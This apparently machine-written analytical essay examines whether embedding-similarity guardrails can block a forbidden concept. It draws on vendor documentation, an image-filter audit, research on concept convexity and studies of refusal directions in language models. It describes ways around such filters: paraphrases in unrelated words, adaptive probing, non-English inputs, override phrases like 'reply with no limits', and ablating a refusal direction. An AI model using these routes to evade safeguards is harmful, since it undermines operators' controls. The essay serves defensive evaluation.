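# Whether similarity-threshold guardrails can bound a forbidden concept

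## What is a similarity-threshold guardrail, and what would it mean to bound a concept?

A guardrail is a check that a company places around an AI model to stop certain requests before the model answers them, or certain answers before the user reads them. The simplest guardrails look for listed words. A similarity-threshold guardrail compares texts by their estimated meaning. The operator writes a few examples of forbidden text, a separate model converts each example and each new text into a list of numbers, and the filter blocks any new text whose numbers are within a fixed threshold of an example's. The operator can extend the filter by adding a few example sentences, without any training. Several gateways (software that relays a company's requests to AI models) now offer this kind of guardrail.

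A similarity-threshold guardrail divides all possible texts into those it blocks and those it allows. Whether it can block every text that belongs to a forbidden concept, and no others, depends on how the similarity scores are produced and on which texts count as belonging to the concept.

Suppose a recipe assistant for people with allergies must not give anyone a recipe containing peanuts. A word filter for "peanut" would miss requests for groundnut stew, since groundnut is another name for peanut, and for satay sauce, which is usually made with peanuts. It would also block a question about what to use in place of peanut butter, which an allergic cook has good reason to ask. That question is safety-adjacent, meaning permitted but close in subject or wording to something forbidden. Comparing meanings instead of words looks like the obvious way to fix all three mistakes.

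### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that a model uses to represent a text or an image. The model that produces it is the encoder, and an encoder is "frozen" if nobody retrains it for the filter. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* covers two text encoders, text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large, whose embeddings contain 1,536 and 3,072 numbers by default. Texts about related things tend to get vectors that point in similar directions, so embeddings are useful for comparing texts even though a reader can't interpret any single number on its own.

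Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors share a direction. For vectors a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of a. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. In two dimensions, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.6, which is an angle of about 53 degrees. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1, so the division drops out. For such vectors |a − b|² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b), and a minimum cosine similarity therefore amounts to a maximum straight-line distance.

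Some encoders also handle images. CLIP, which the best-known image filter uses, places images and short texts in the same space, so a photograph of a dog lands near the words "a photo of a dog". The newer encoder in Google's *Gemini Embedding 2* accepts both an image and a text in a single request.

### From similarity to a decision

The operator sets up the filter once, by choosing example texts, running them through the encoder and storing the resulting embeddings. A stored embedding that represents a concept is called a prototype. For each incoming text, the filter computes an embedding with the same encoder, takes its cosine similarity to every prototype, reduces those similarities to one score and compares that score with the threshold.

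The score is usually the highest of the similarities, so one close example is enough to push a text over the threshold. The open-source router in vLLM's *Signal-Decision Driven Architecture* (2025) also offers the mean, which requires a text to resemble the examples as a whole. If all vectors have length 1, the mean similarity to several examples equals the dot product with their average vector. An operator who stores only one averaged prototype therefore gets the same ranking of inputs as with the mean and only has to rescale the threshold.

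A deny filter blocks what is close to forbidden examples and lets the rest through. With x for the embedding of the input and d₁, d₂, … for the forbidden prototypes, the rule is:

block x if maxᵢ cos(x, dᵢ) ≥ τ_deny

An allow filter lets through what is close to permitted examples a₁, a₂, … and blocks the rest:

block x if maxⱼ cos(x, aⱼ) < τ_allow

An operator who uses both lists requires a text to clear both tests:

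pass x only if maxᵢ cos(x, dᵢ) < τ_deny and maxⱼ cos(x, aⱼ) ≥ τ_allow

Suppose the recipe assistant has a deny filter with two stored examples, "recipe for peanut butter cookies" and "how to make peanut brittle", and a threshold of 0.47. A user asks for peanut butter fudge. The request scores 0.71 against the cookie example and 0.62 against the brittle example. The filter blocks it because the higher score is above the threshold. The table adds four more requests. All the scores are invented, but their approximate size is realistic for text-embedding-3-small.

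| Request | Cookies | Brittle | Highest | Filter's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut butter fudge | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.71 | Block | Block |
| Cookies with sunflower-seed butter instead of peanut butter | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.66 | Block | Pass |
| Groundnut stew | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.46 | Pass | Block |
| Satay sauce | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.38 | Pass | Block |
| Lentil soup | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.24 | Pass | Pass |

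Lowering the threshold to 0.38 would block the stew and the satay, but the sunflower-seed cookies would stay blocked too. Raising it above 0.66 would allow the cookies, but also both peanut dishes. With these scores, no threshold sorts all five requests correctly, because a permitted request scores higher than two forbidden ones and moving the threshold doesn't change their order.

### Thresholds in real products

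AISIX, a gateway from the company API7, follows these rules closely. The worked example in API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails* uses text-embedding-3-small as the encoder, a threshold of 0.47, and a deny list of two sentences that try to make a model ignore its instructions. A question about tomorrow's weather in Shanghai passes. A demand to disregard everything said earlier and "reply with no limits" gets an error message instead of an answer, though neither stored sentence contains its phrasing. For a second policy, API7 lists three customer-support questions as permitted topics and sets an allow threshold of 0.3. It warns that a bare "ok, thanks" may resemble none of the permitted examples and so cause the whole request to be blocked.

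API7 says it chose 0.47 because that threshold separates the two test requests, and it does not recommend the value for production use.

Another vendor's guide, WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guardrail*, recommends a different range, 0.85 to 0.94, "for most use cases", for both deny and allow lists, and advises against anything below 0.60. Yet WSO2 sets the default at 0.65 and suggests starting there, although it says thresholds in that band may block loosely related prompts. Every example for a separate WSO2 product, API Manager, uses a threshold of 80 (per cent). A threshold of 0.85 allows an angle of about 32 degrees between an input and a stored example, 0.65 allows about 49 and 0.47 about 62.

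Kong's *AI Semantic Prompt Guard Policy*, like API7 and WSO2, gives a deny match precedence over an allow match. But it reports a distance, so a low number means a close match. Microsoft's *Custom categories* describes a rapid-response option for new kinds of harmful text. This option combines embedding search with a lightweight classifier, so the decision does not depend on similarity alone.

These thresholds are hard to call right or wrong because a similarity score means something only for the encoder that produced it. API7 warns of this in another edition of its guide, but WSO2 publishes one set of ranges for encoders from several suppliers. The measurements in API7's *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails* suggest that one set cannot fit them all. On 1 September 2026, the company ran the same 250 test texts, half English and half Chinese, through five encoders. In English, harmless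 texts unrelated to the forbidden examples scored at most 0.198 with text-embedding-3-large and up to 0.542 with Google's gemini-embedding-001. A deny threshold of 0.55 would block none of the harmless texts with the first encoder and 55% of the harmless texts with the second.

A threshold can also fail by letting forbidden attempts through. API7's forbidden attempts had a median score of 0.448 with text-embedding-3-small, so WSO2's default threshold of 0.65 would have let at least half of them through, and a threshold of 0.85 would have let through at least as many.

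Scores also depend on language. When API7 kept the deny list in English and sent Chinese texts, the median score for forbidden attempts fell from 0.487 to 0.378 with text-embedding-3-large. That is below the 0.43 threshold API7 had worked out for that encoder. Deny examples in Chinese raised the median to 0.463. Kong lists the same weakness among its product's known limitations and advises combining the filter with other controls.

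What a similarity score means depends on the code that runs the encoder as well as on the encoder itself. vLLM's *From Text to Multimodal Routing* (2026) describes a test in which developers ran the same passport image through one model twice. Its similarity to the relevant passport prototype was 0.72 with the model's reference code and 0.16 with the code they had deployed. They traced the gap to three faults in the deployed code: it condensed the model's internal output into a vector by the wrong method, skipped a rescaling of pixel values and resized images differently. The faulty version had ranked the wrong subject area highest for 9 of 11 test images. A threshold therefore applies only to the pipeline it was set for, and an operator who changes any part of that pipeline has to measure the scores again.

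### The Stable Diffusion image filter

The best-known filter of this design came with Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022. Boykis (2022) investigated the filter after it censored a harmless picture of dolphins, and described how it works. The generator produces an image, CLIP turns the image into an embedding, and the filter compares that embedding with 17 fixed embeddings of sensitive concepts. If any similarity is too high, the user gets a black rectangle instead of the image.

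A copy of the released code on Hugging Face fills in the arithmetic. Each of the 17 concepts has its own threshold. For concept k the filter computes

score_k = cos(x, c_k) − τ_k + adjustment

and blacks out the image if any score is above zero. The adjustment is normally 0. Three further embeddings, for "special care" concepts, have thresholds of their own. A match with one of them does not block anything by itself. It sets the adjustment to 0.01, which has the same effect as lowering all 17 thresholds by 0.01. A comment in the code notes that a larger value makes the filter stronger and also makes it likelier to catch benign images. The developers of Bumblebee, a reimplementation with the same 17 and 3 concepts, describe the thresholds as "hand-engineered".

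Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested the Stable Diffusion filter alongside two classifiers trained on labelled examples to score images for harm. All the test images were harmless, so every flag was a mistake. The filter flagged 131 of 11,685 pictures without people (1.1%) and 520 of 11,106 web pictures with people (4.7%). Its mistakes included pictures of sausages, bananas and doughnuts. Neither trained classifier flagged the pictures that showed only food. The team suspected that some of the filter's 17 concepts, whose names its makers had not disclosed, represent similar shapes. They did not measure how much forbidden material the filter missed, partly because they lacked a properly labelled test set and partly because of ethical concerns about collecting one.

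*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) includes a later comparison that counts both unsafe images a filter misses and safe images it flags. Two people sorted 400 generated images into safe and unsafe. The Stable Diffusion filter agreed with their joint verdict on 59.0% of the images, compared with about 50% for random guessing, and a current moderation service agreed on 89.2%.

### What bounding a concept requires

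Let F be the set of all forbidden inputs, P the set of all permitted ones, and B the blocked region, meaning everything the filter would block. Coverage is the share of F that falls inside B. Selectivity is the degree to which P stays outside it. A filter bounds a concept if coverage and selectivity are both complete over all inputs. For a deny filter with score s(x) and threshold τ, that means

s(x) ≥ τ for every x in F, and s(x) < τ for every x in P.

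For a threshold to bound a concept, every forbidden input has to score higher than every permitted one. This includes texts nobody has written yet, in any language and at any length, so a single request for groundnut stew that scores 0.46 refutes the claim. The definition also assumes that forbidden inputs cluster in embedding space, apart from permitted ones, which is an empirical question.

Researchers usually report how well scores separate forbidden inputs from permitted ones using either AUROC or FPR@95. AUROC is the chance that a random forbidden input scores above a random permitted one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The peanut table has three forbidden requests and two permitted ones, and the forbidden request scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, for an AUROC of 0.67. FPR@95 is the share of permitted inputs that the filter flags when its threshold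 is low enough to catch 95% of forbidden ones. With only three forbidden requests, the filter has to catch all three to reach 95%, so the threshold drops to 0.38 and the filter flags one of the two permitted requests, for an FPR@95 of 50%. Even a perfect result on either measure covers only the sampled inputs, whereas bounding a concept concerns all inputs.

Many operators would be content with less, such as a low average error rate on the requests people ordinarily send. This is much easier to achieve, since a rare phrasing barely changes the average. Statistical methods can also set a threshold that keeps the rate below a chosen level. But the rate depends on the traffic as well as the filter. Leu and colleagues got error rates of 1.1% and 4.7% on two sets of pictures, using the same filter and thresholds. In the second set, the filter wrongly flagged 9.1% of the pictures showing children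 and 4.0% of those showing adults.

API7's test gives a rough idea of coverage at a fixed selectivity. For each encoder, the company used the lowest threshold that blocked no more than 5% of 40 harmless English texts, many on topics related to the forbidden ones. It then counted how many of 75 forbidden attempts the filter caught. The attempts formed five equal groups, ranging from near paraphrases of a stored example to texts that pursued the same goal in unrelated words. The column for all attempts combines the five groups.

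| Encoder | Threshold | All attempts caught | Near paraphrases caught | Same goal, unrelated words: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.47 | 47% | 100% | 20% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.43 | 63% | 100% | 40% |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.67 | 89% | 100% | 73% |
| qwen3-embedding-8b | 0.63 | 59% | 100% | 20% |
| bge-m3 | 0.61 | 49% | 100% | 13% |

The exact percentages deserve little weight because each group has only 15 texts, written by a vendor, but the gap between the last two columns is too large for those limitations to explain. No threshold would have completely separated the forbidden attempts from harmless texts on related topics. With four of the encoders, 44% to 57% of the forbidden attempts scored no higher than the top-scoring harmless text on a related topic; with gemini-embedding-001, 12% did. API7 pooled five policies here, on subjects as different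 as weapons and mentions of competitors, and a separate threshold for each might do somewhat better.

Achieving a low error rate against people who adapt to the filter is harder than achieving one on typical traffic. It is still a weaker goal than bounding the concept, because the filter can miss forbidden texts that nobody finds without causing harm. People who adapt try a wording, learn whether it passed, and try another, so they may spend all their effort in the part of the concept where coverage is worst. A filter that catches every near paraphrase but only a fifth of the remote ones could have a low average error rate on ordinary traffic and still delay such a user by only a few minutes.

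The operator partly controls how much the user learns from each attempt. WSO2 has an optional setting that returns the matching forbidden phrase and the similarity score with the refusal. Kong has a similar mode but advises against using it for clients outside the organisation, and API7 never discloses the matched example. Withholding the score slows the search, but the user still learns whether each request went through.

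## Does a forbidden concept occupy one compact region?

A threshold around one stored example blocks everything within a fixed angle of that example, which is a single round patch of embedding space. Such a filter would suit a concept whose members all lie in one patch of roughly that shape, with no permitted items among them. Philosophers and psychologists debated the shapes of concepts long before these filters existed, and part of that debate applies to the filters too.

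### The dispute over convexity

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors represents concepts as regions of a "conceptual space". The dimensions of the space are qualities such as hue, brightness, weight or size, and distance stands for dissimilarity. His best-known claim is that natural concepts, roughly those that people learn easily and have everyday words for, occupy convex regions. A region S is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it:

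t·x + (1 − t)·y is in S for all x and y in S and every t from 0 to 1.

If two shades both count as red, every shade between them should too. Balkenius and Gärdenfors (2016), in *Spaces in the Brain*, give colours, tastes and vowels as examples of this pattern, called convexity, and argue that it makes categories easier to learn and communicate. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a study that provides some experimental support for colour. The study scored colour vocabularies by how fully their terms fill the smallest convex regions around them, and found that learning accuracy was higher for the more convex vocabularies.

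Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on games, published in 1953, suggest that a concept may not occupy one compact region. Chess, patience and throwing a ball against a wall have no obvious feature in common that makes them all games. They resemble one another as members of a family do, with different pairs alike in different ways. Such a concept could form a chain of overlapping clusters in a space, with its ends far apart and other concepts lying inside its bends.

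Hernández-Conde (2017), in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, disputes the convexity claim, objecting among other things that convex properties can combine into a region that is not convex. Gärdenfors (2019), in *Convexity is an empirical law in the theory of conceptual spaces*, replied that convexity is a prediction to test in each domain, and that a list of ways it could fail is not a counterexample. But he conceded that a belief in prototypes by itself supports only the weaker claim that concepts are star-shaped. A region is star-shaped if it has some central point from which the straight line to every member stays inside the region. Bechberger and Kühnberger (2018), in *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations*, had already rebuilt the theory on star-shaped regions because they saw a problem with convexity.

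The weaker claim doesn't much help a filter that uses one averaged prototype. A circle that reaches the tips of a five-pointed star also includes the gaps between its arms. Even convexity would not be enough, because a long, thin region is convex, yet most of any circle that contains it lies outside the region.

Hernández-Conde also argued that the concept of a swan violates convexity, because swans are white or black but none of the colours in between. Gärdenfors answered that colour does not define a swan, so a yellow bird that was otherwise like a swan would count as one. A theorist can set aside a dimension that is irrelevant to the concept, but cosine similarity counts every dimension of the embedding, including any that reflect the language of the text. In API7's tests, the difference in language was enough to push Chinese texts below a threshold set using English.

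### Convexity in neural networks

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, measured convexity in networks for images, speech, wrist-sensor data, blood-cell photographs and newsgroup posts. They took two points that a network assigned to the same class, chose ten evenly spaced points on the line between them, and ran these through the rest of the network. The score was the share of these points that stayed in the class. For a second score, they linked each data point to its ten nearest neighbours, found the shortest path through these links between two members of a class, and measured how much of the path stayed in the class.

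Both scores were well above those for random labels in all five domains, and training a network further on the labels generally raised them. Classes that were more convex before this training tended to be easier to recognise after it, though the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.24. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation between convexity and agreement with human judgements in image models.

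These results are less encouraging for similarity filters than they first appear. Tětková and colleagues used the network's own predictions as labels, so they measured the shape of the examples the network assigns to a class, which may leave out true members. The way the final classifier works guarantees a perfect straight-line score in a network's last layer. The newsgroup labels were ordinary discussion topics, which embeddings tend to represent well.

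Convexity can vary considerably between categories, even within one sentence encoder. *A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations* (2026) applies a similar path test to seven categories of supposed mental states. With one encoder and ten neighbours per point, the average score ranged from 0.71 for "Growth" to 0.93 for "Collapse". I see no reason to expect more uniform scores from the categories of a safety policy, although the paper's subject is very different from content moderation.

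### Is "forbidden" a natural concept?

"Forbidden" is a poor candidate for a natural concept in Gärdenfors's sense, because a policy is usually a list of unlike things, and an input is forbidden if it matches any item on the list. Tětková and colleagues point out that the overlap of two convex regions ("and") is always convex, but their union ("or") may not be.

Suppose the recipe assistant's policy bans both peanut recipes and advice on doses of allergy medicine. A question about how to spot peanuts on a food label might well lie between the two. The assistant should answer it, but a single large region around both topics would block it. An operator can avoid this by storing separate examples for each topic, so a policy that covers scattered topics doesn't by itself defeat a similarity filter. The filter does, however, need there to be no permitted texts close to any example.

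Dependence on context is a harder problem. The same request for peanut brittle might be forbidden when it comes from an allergic customer and permitted when it comes from a baker testing the product. If two such requests have the same embedding, any score computed from the embedding alone will be the same for both, so they fall on the same side of every threshold and the filter gets one of them wrong. Storing more examples cannot fix this, and neither can training a classifier on the same embeddings.

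The operator can distinguish the two cases only by giving the filter more information, such as by embedding the user's role or the earlier conversation along with the request. The two embeddings will then usually differ, but whether they differ enough depends on how strongly the encoder responds to the words that determine whether the request is allowed.

### Unsafe prompts and their nearest safe variants

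Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safe-Embed*, tested this on eleven encoders. Most have since been superseded, but one was text-embedding-3-large, which API7 was still testing in September 2026. Because some encoders give high similarities to any two texts, the team rescaled each score using the average for random pairs of prompts:

normalised similarity = (cos − average) / (1 − average)

A score of 0 means two prompts are as similar as a random pair, and 1 means their embeddings point in the same direction.

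The first test used 250 pairs of an unsafe prompt and a similar safe one, divided into ten types. Encoders did fairly well on figurative language (an average of 0.359) and words with two meanings (0.419). They did worst where safety depended on the setting or on what the user wanted to do with the subject. Pairs that differed in context averaged 0.592. In one such pair, both prompts ask how to steal a car, but only the safe one says that the car is in the game GTA 4. Pairs about history averaged 0.637. In one of these, the safe prompt asks why Hitler attacked Poland, and the unsafe one asks why he was right to do so.

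In a second test, Kim and colleagues defined the "safety-boundary similarity" of an unsafe prompt as its similarity to the closest possible safe prompt. Nobody can search all safe prompts, so they approximated it by asking GPT-4 to turn each of 939 unsafe prompts into five safe ones by changing a small part. They kept the highest of the five similarities for each prompt. The averages ranged from 0.571 to 0.732, depending on the encoder. These are lower bounds, because a wider search could raise the averages but not lower them.

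For text-embedding-3-large the average was 0.636. Undoing the rescaling with the random-pair average of 0.127 gives an ordinary cosine similarity of about 0.68. That is well above both API7's threshold for this encoder (0.43) and the median score of its forbidden English attempts (0.487). The comparison is rough because the two tests used different texts. Still, if an operator stored these unsafe prompts as deny examples, the safe variant closest to each prompt would typically score higher than most of API7's forbidden attempts. A threshold high enough to allow that variant would also allow most of those attempts.

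Some forbidden categories cluster much more tightly than others. For each of the 939 unsafe prompts, Kim and colleagues counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours among the rest belonged to the same type of harm, out of twelve types. Requests for personal information and prompts built on stereotypes had the most neighbours of their own type, while disinformation and hate speech had the fewest. The disinformation prompts shared a purpose but little subject matter. They ranged from a rumour about 5G to posting one comment on thousands of websites. Text-embedding-3-large did worse here than ST5-Base, a much smaller model, so a general-purpose ranking of encoders would not have predicted the results. The test compared unsafe prompts only with each other, so permitted prompts may fall inside even a tight cluster.

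### Seven unsafe categories in an image generator's text encoder

Some safeguards for image generators edit a prompt's embedding instead of blocking the prompt. They treat unsafety as a set of directions in embedding space and remove the part of the embedding that lies along those directions. The generator then makes an image from what is left. The combinations of k independent directions form a subspace of rank k, which is a line when k is 1 and a plane when k is 2. In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) examined whether one such subspace could work for every kind of unsafe content.

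The researchers worked mainly with the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose embeddings each contain 768 numbers. Their seven categories were harassment, hate, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and violence. They used a language model to generate 30 words or short phrases for each category, then fitted a subspace to the embeddings of each set.

They used principal angles to compare two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and this repeats until there are k angles. If the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of UᵀV. The overlap score is the average of the squared cosines, which is 1 if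 the subspaces coincide and k/768 on average if they are random.

The subspace for a category depended heavily on which terms went into it. Two separate samples of five terms from the same unsafe category gave subspaces with an average overlap of 0.342, and samples of ten gave 0.563. Benign categories gave similar overlaps of 0.372 and 0.618, so the instability is a general feature of short word lists and is not specific to unsafe content. The team also reports figures for separate samples of 20, which is puzzling because two such samples cannot come from a list of 30.

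The average overlap was 0.028 between different unsafe categories, 0.021 between unrelated benign categories, and 0.076 between groups of dog breeds, which Park and colleagues included as an example of a coherent family. The unsafe categories thus looked more like unrelated subjects than like a family. They then fitted a subspace to six of the categories. It captured much less of the seventh category than of those six, and adding more directions to the subspace did not close the gap.

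They also calculated effective rank, which estimates how many directions a set of embeddings really uses. Let pⱼ be the share of the set's total variation that lies along its j-th main direction. Then

effective rank = exp(−Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ)

The effective rank is m if the variation is spread equally over m directions, and about 1.4 if 90% of it lies along one direction and 10% along another. Single categories of 30 terms had an effective rank of around 22, out of a possible 29. All seven categories pooled, with 210 terms, had 187.47 out of a possible 209. The maximum is one less than the number of terms because the calculation first subtracts the average embedding.

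The two figures are slightly inconsistent. Under this formula, the pooled value can exceed the sum of the seven category values by at most 6. Seven times 22 is 154, so the pooled value should be no more than 160. A pooled value of 187 would require the categories to average about 26. Wherever the error lies, it is too small to make it plausible that a handful of directions could capture all seven categories.

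These results are good evidence against removing one small unsafe subspace, but they don't show whether the unsafe terms are close together, which is what matters for a similarity threshold. Effective rank does not depend on the size of a cluster, so shrinking all the terms towards their centre would leave it unchanged. A small ball of points spread evenly in every direction has the highest effective rank possible, yet one threshold can enclose it. The overlap scores are similarly limited because Park and colleagues subtracted each category's average before comparing categories, so two categories could lie side by side and still have almost no overlap.

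### False alarms on safety-adjacent terms

In another test, which matters more for thresholds, Park and colleagues fitted a linear boundary, a flat cut through embedding space, to separate unsafe terms from general benign ones such as "river" and "bread". It caught 94.5% of unsafe terms held out from fitting and wrongly flagged 3.4% of general benign terms. But it flagged 27.0% of permitted terms from combat sports, military history, action films, emergency medicine, and hunting and butchery.

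On a site for first-aid instructors or martial arts clubs, the 27.0% would be more relevant than the 3.4%. If such a site received 100 safety-adjacent terms for every unsafe one, this boundary would flag about 29 permitted terms for each unsafe term it caught. An operator who tested the filter only on unrelated harmless text would see just the 3.4% and might be satisfied.

For embeddings of length 1, a threshold around a single prototype is also a flat cut. The fitted boundary had an advantage over such a filter because its direction was based on both unsafe and benign examples. However, those examples included no safety-adjacent terms, and adding them might remove some of the false alarms. Covering a category with many small patches, one around each stored example, might also do better than one flat cut.

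Some errors are unavoidable with these lists. "Bleeding" appears as an unsafe term under self-harm and as a permitted one under emergency medicine, and "skinning" appears under both shocking content and butchery. The same word has the same embedding, so no boundary of any shape can classify both entries correctly. These overlaps account for at most two of the 150 safety-adjacent terms. The other false alarms come from terms that are merely close to unsafe ones, and better examples or a better encoder could reduce them.

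The team also removed a pooled unsafe subspace from the embeddings and compared each term's nearest neighbours before and after to see which terms kept their meaning. Unsafe terms changed most, followed by safety-adjacent terms and then general benign terms. This order also held in two other text encoders, T5 and a larger version of CLIP. Removing more directions did more damage to the permitted terms. However, all the tests used isolated words and short phrases, and a full sentence about a boxing class may give an encoder more context than the word "punch".

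### Matched pairs as a remedy

The safeguard that Park and colleagues propose, CALM, replaces the single unsafe subspace with local comparisons. It pairs each unsafe term with a permitted one from nearby: "vandalism" with "mural painting", "poaching" with "wildlife watching", "overdose" with "medicine". With uᵢ for the unsafe term's embedding and bᵢ for its partner's, each pair gives a prompt x the margin

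mᵢ = cos(x, uᵢ) − cos(x, bᵢ)

A positive margin means the prompt is closer to the unsafe term. CALM combines the margins within each category and selects up to three categories with a positive total. It then moves the offending parts of the prompt's representation just far enough towards the permitted side, and makes a related correction during the early steps of image generation. A prompt that matches no category goes through unchanged.

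This worked better than removing one subspace. On Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts designed to get forbidden images out of protected generators, the success rate was 79.7% with no safeguard, 27.8% with SAFREE, an earlier safeguard that removes a global subspace, and 7.6% with CALM. On the harder MMA-Diffusion prompts, the rates were 96.2%, 60.3% and 18.2%, respectively. Both tests counted only nudity. A broader test used 379 prompts covering all seven categories, and the average rate of unsafe images fell from 37.8% to 15.9%. Images for ordinary captions matched their text almost as well as before.

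The same comparison could improve a filter that blocks requests. In the peanut example, the request for cookies with sunflower-seed butter scored 0.66 against a stored peanut butter cookie recipe. If the operator paired that recipe with a permitted sunflower-seed version, the request would be closer to the permitted recipe than to the peanut one, and the filter could let it through. Matched pairs can prevent false alarms caused by shared subject matter, but only if someone has thought of a suitable partner.

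The pairs help less with forbidden texts that are far from every stored example. CALM's performance held up when the team kept only a quarter of the pairs, so it doesn't need an exhaustive list, but 18.2% of the MMA-Diffusion attacks still got through. Park and colleagues say that attackers who know the pairs or the routing thresholds remain a challenge, and describe CALM as one layer of protection. Pairs also can't distinguish between contexts that the embedding doesn't record. For example, CALM's list pairs "bleeding" with "redness" under self-harm, so the word "bleeding" on its own gets a positive margin from that pair whether it comes from someone in danger or from a first-aid instructor.

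### One harm direction or several?

Researchers have looked for simpler geometry inside the language models that answer the requests, usually starting from the linear representation hypothesis. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) describes this as the hypothesis that many abstract concepts, including harmfulness, correspond to approximately straight directions in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. If harmfulness had a single direction, a filter could measure how far a text lies along it and block everything past a fixed point. The forbidden texts could be widely scattered, as long as they all lay past that point.

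Much of the evidence concerns refusal, which is a behaviour of the model and not a property of the request. *Minionese* (2026) recounts the main steps. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) then reported cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions, in every model tested, and any direction inside a cone could control refusal. Also in 2025, Zhao and colleagues separated refusal from harmfulness. *HARC* (2026) explains that they took the harmfulness direction from the last word of the user's instruction and the refusal direction from just after it. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

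Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of eleven sets of prompts, including dangerous requests, hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost at right angles. Yet pushing the model along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. A model can therefore refuse for quite different reasons through a shared mechanism, so finding that mechanism does not show which requests a filter should group together.

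Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) make the best case that harmful content itself has a single direction, in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They trained a separate linear classifier for each of 55 kinds of harm, using activations from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the 55 classifiers. They call this measure effective rank, as *Keep It CALM* does, but they calculate it differently and use it to describe the classifiers' directions instead of the texts. Both findings can be true because widely scattered categories can lie on the same side of one flat boundary.

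I would not rely heavily on that result, though, because each classifier had only ten harmful prompts to learn from, and the safe examples were ten ordinary instructions from one dataset. All 55 classifiers may have partly learned to tell the two datasets apart. When Shah and colleagues removed each classifier's direction and trained again, the new classifiers were still accurate, so one direction had not captured everything that separated harmful prompts from safe ones. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports a related pattern in Google's Gemma model. A classifier that could use every dimension was able to separate self-harm posts from others, but the line between the two groups' averages separated them poorly. A filter that stored only those two averages would miss most of that signal.

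The 55 classifiers also transferred badly. Their average accuracy was 90% on held-out prompts from the original datasets, but when Shah and colleagues combined them into one detector and tested it on harmful prompts and maths problems from other sources, average accuracy fell to 65%. The detector misclassified few of the maths problems. Most of its mistakes were harmful prompts that it classed as safe, especially when it used the model's earliest or latest layers.

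## What shapes can a threshold on similarity describe?

A filter with many stored examples can cover a scattered concept, but only with round patches called spherical caps. Embeddings of length 1 lie on a sphere of radius 1, in as many dimensions as the embedding has numbers. The points whose cosine similarity to a stored example is at least t form a cap centred on that example, like the part of a globe north of a given latitude. The angle from the cap's centre to its edge is arccos t, which is about 37 degrees for t = 0.8.

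When the filter scores an input by its highest similarity to any stored example, the blocked region is a union of caps, one for each example. Scoring by mean similarity gives a single cap, however many examples the operator stores, because it ranks inputs in the same order as similarity to one averaged prototype.

The matched pairs from the previous section give another shape, a half-space. The margin between a forbidden example u and its permitted partner b equals x · (u − b), so the inputs closer to u than to b lie on one side of a flat cut through the centre of the sphere. That side contains half of all possible directions. Lentil soup must fall on one side of the cut between peanut butter cookies and sunflower-seed cookies, although it has little to do with either. A filter that blocks requests would therefore need to check that an input is both close to u and closer to u than to b, which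 leaves a cap with a slice removed.

With enough small caps, an operator can match any finite list exactly by storing every forbidden text and setting t close to 1, as long as no forbidden text shares an embedding with a permitted one. The difficulty is the number of caps needed to cover texts that nobody has listed.

### The size of one cap

On an ordinary globe, a 37-degree cap covers a tenth of the surface. In 384 dimensions, the size of the embeddings from Hugging Face's *E5-small-v2*, it covers almost nothing. To calculate its share, place the stored example on the first axis, so that an input's similarity to it is the input's first coordinate. For a random point on the sphere in d dimensions, the square of that coordinate, v, follows a Beta(1/2, (d − 1)/2) distribution, one of the standard facts that Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval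 Models?*, use in their proofs. Its density is

C · v^(−1/2) · (1 − v)^((d−3)/2)

where C makes the total 1 and is close to √(d/2π) when d is large. The cap's share is half the probability that v ≥ t², because the other half belongs to the cap on the opposite side. Within that range v^(−1/2) is at most 1/t, and the remaining factor has an exact integral, so

share ≤ C / (t(d − 1)) · (1 − t²)^((d−1)/2)

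For d = 384 and t = 0.8, the last factor is 0.6³⁸³, or about 10⁻⁸⁵. This factor alone puts the share below 10⁻⁸⁴, and multiplying by the fraction in front gives about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁷. As a check, the same formula gives 11% for the globe, where the true share is 10%.

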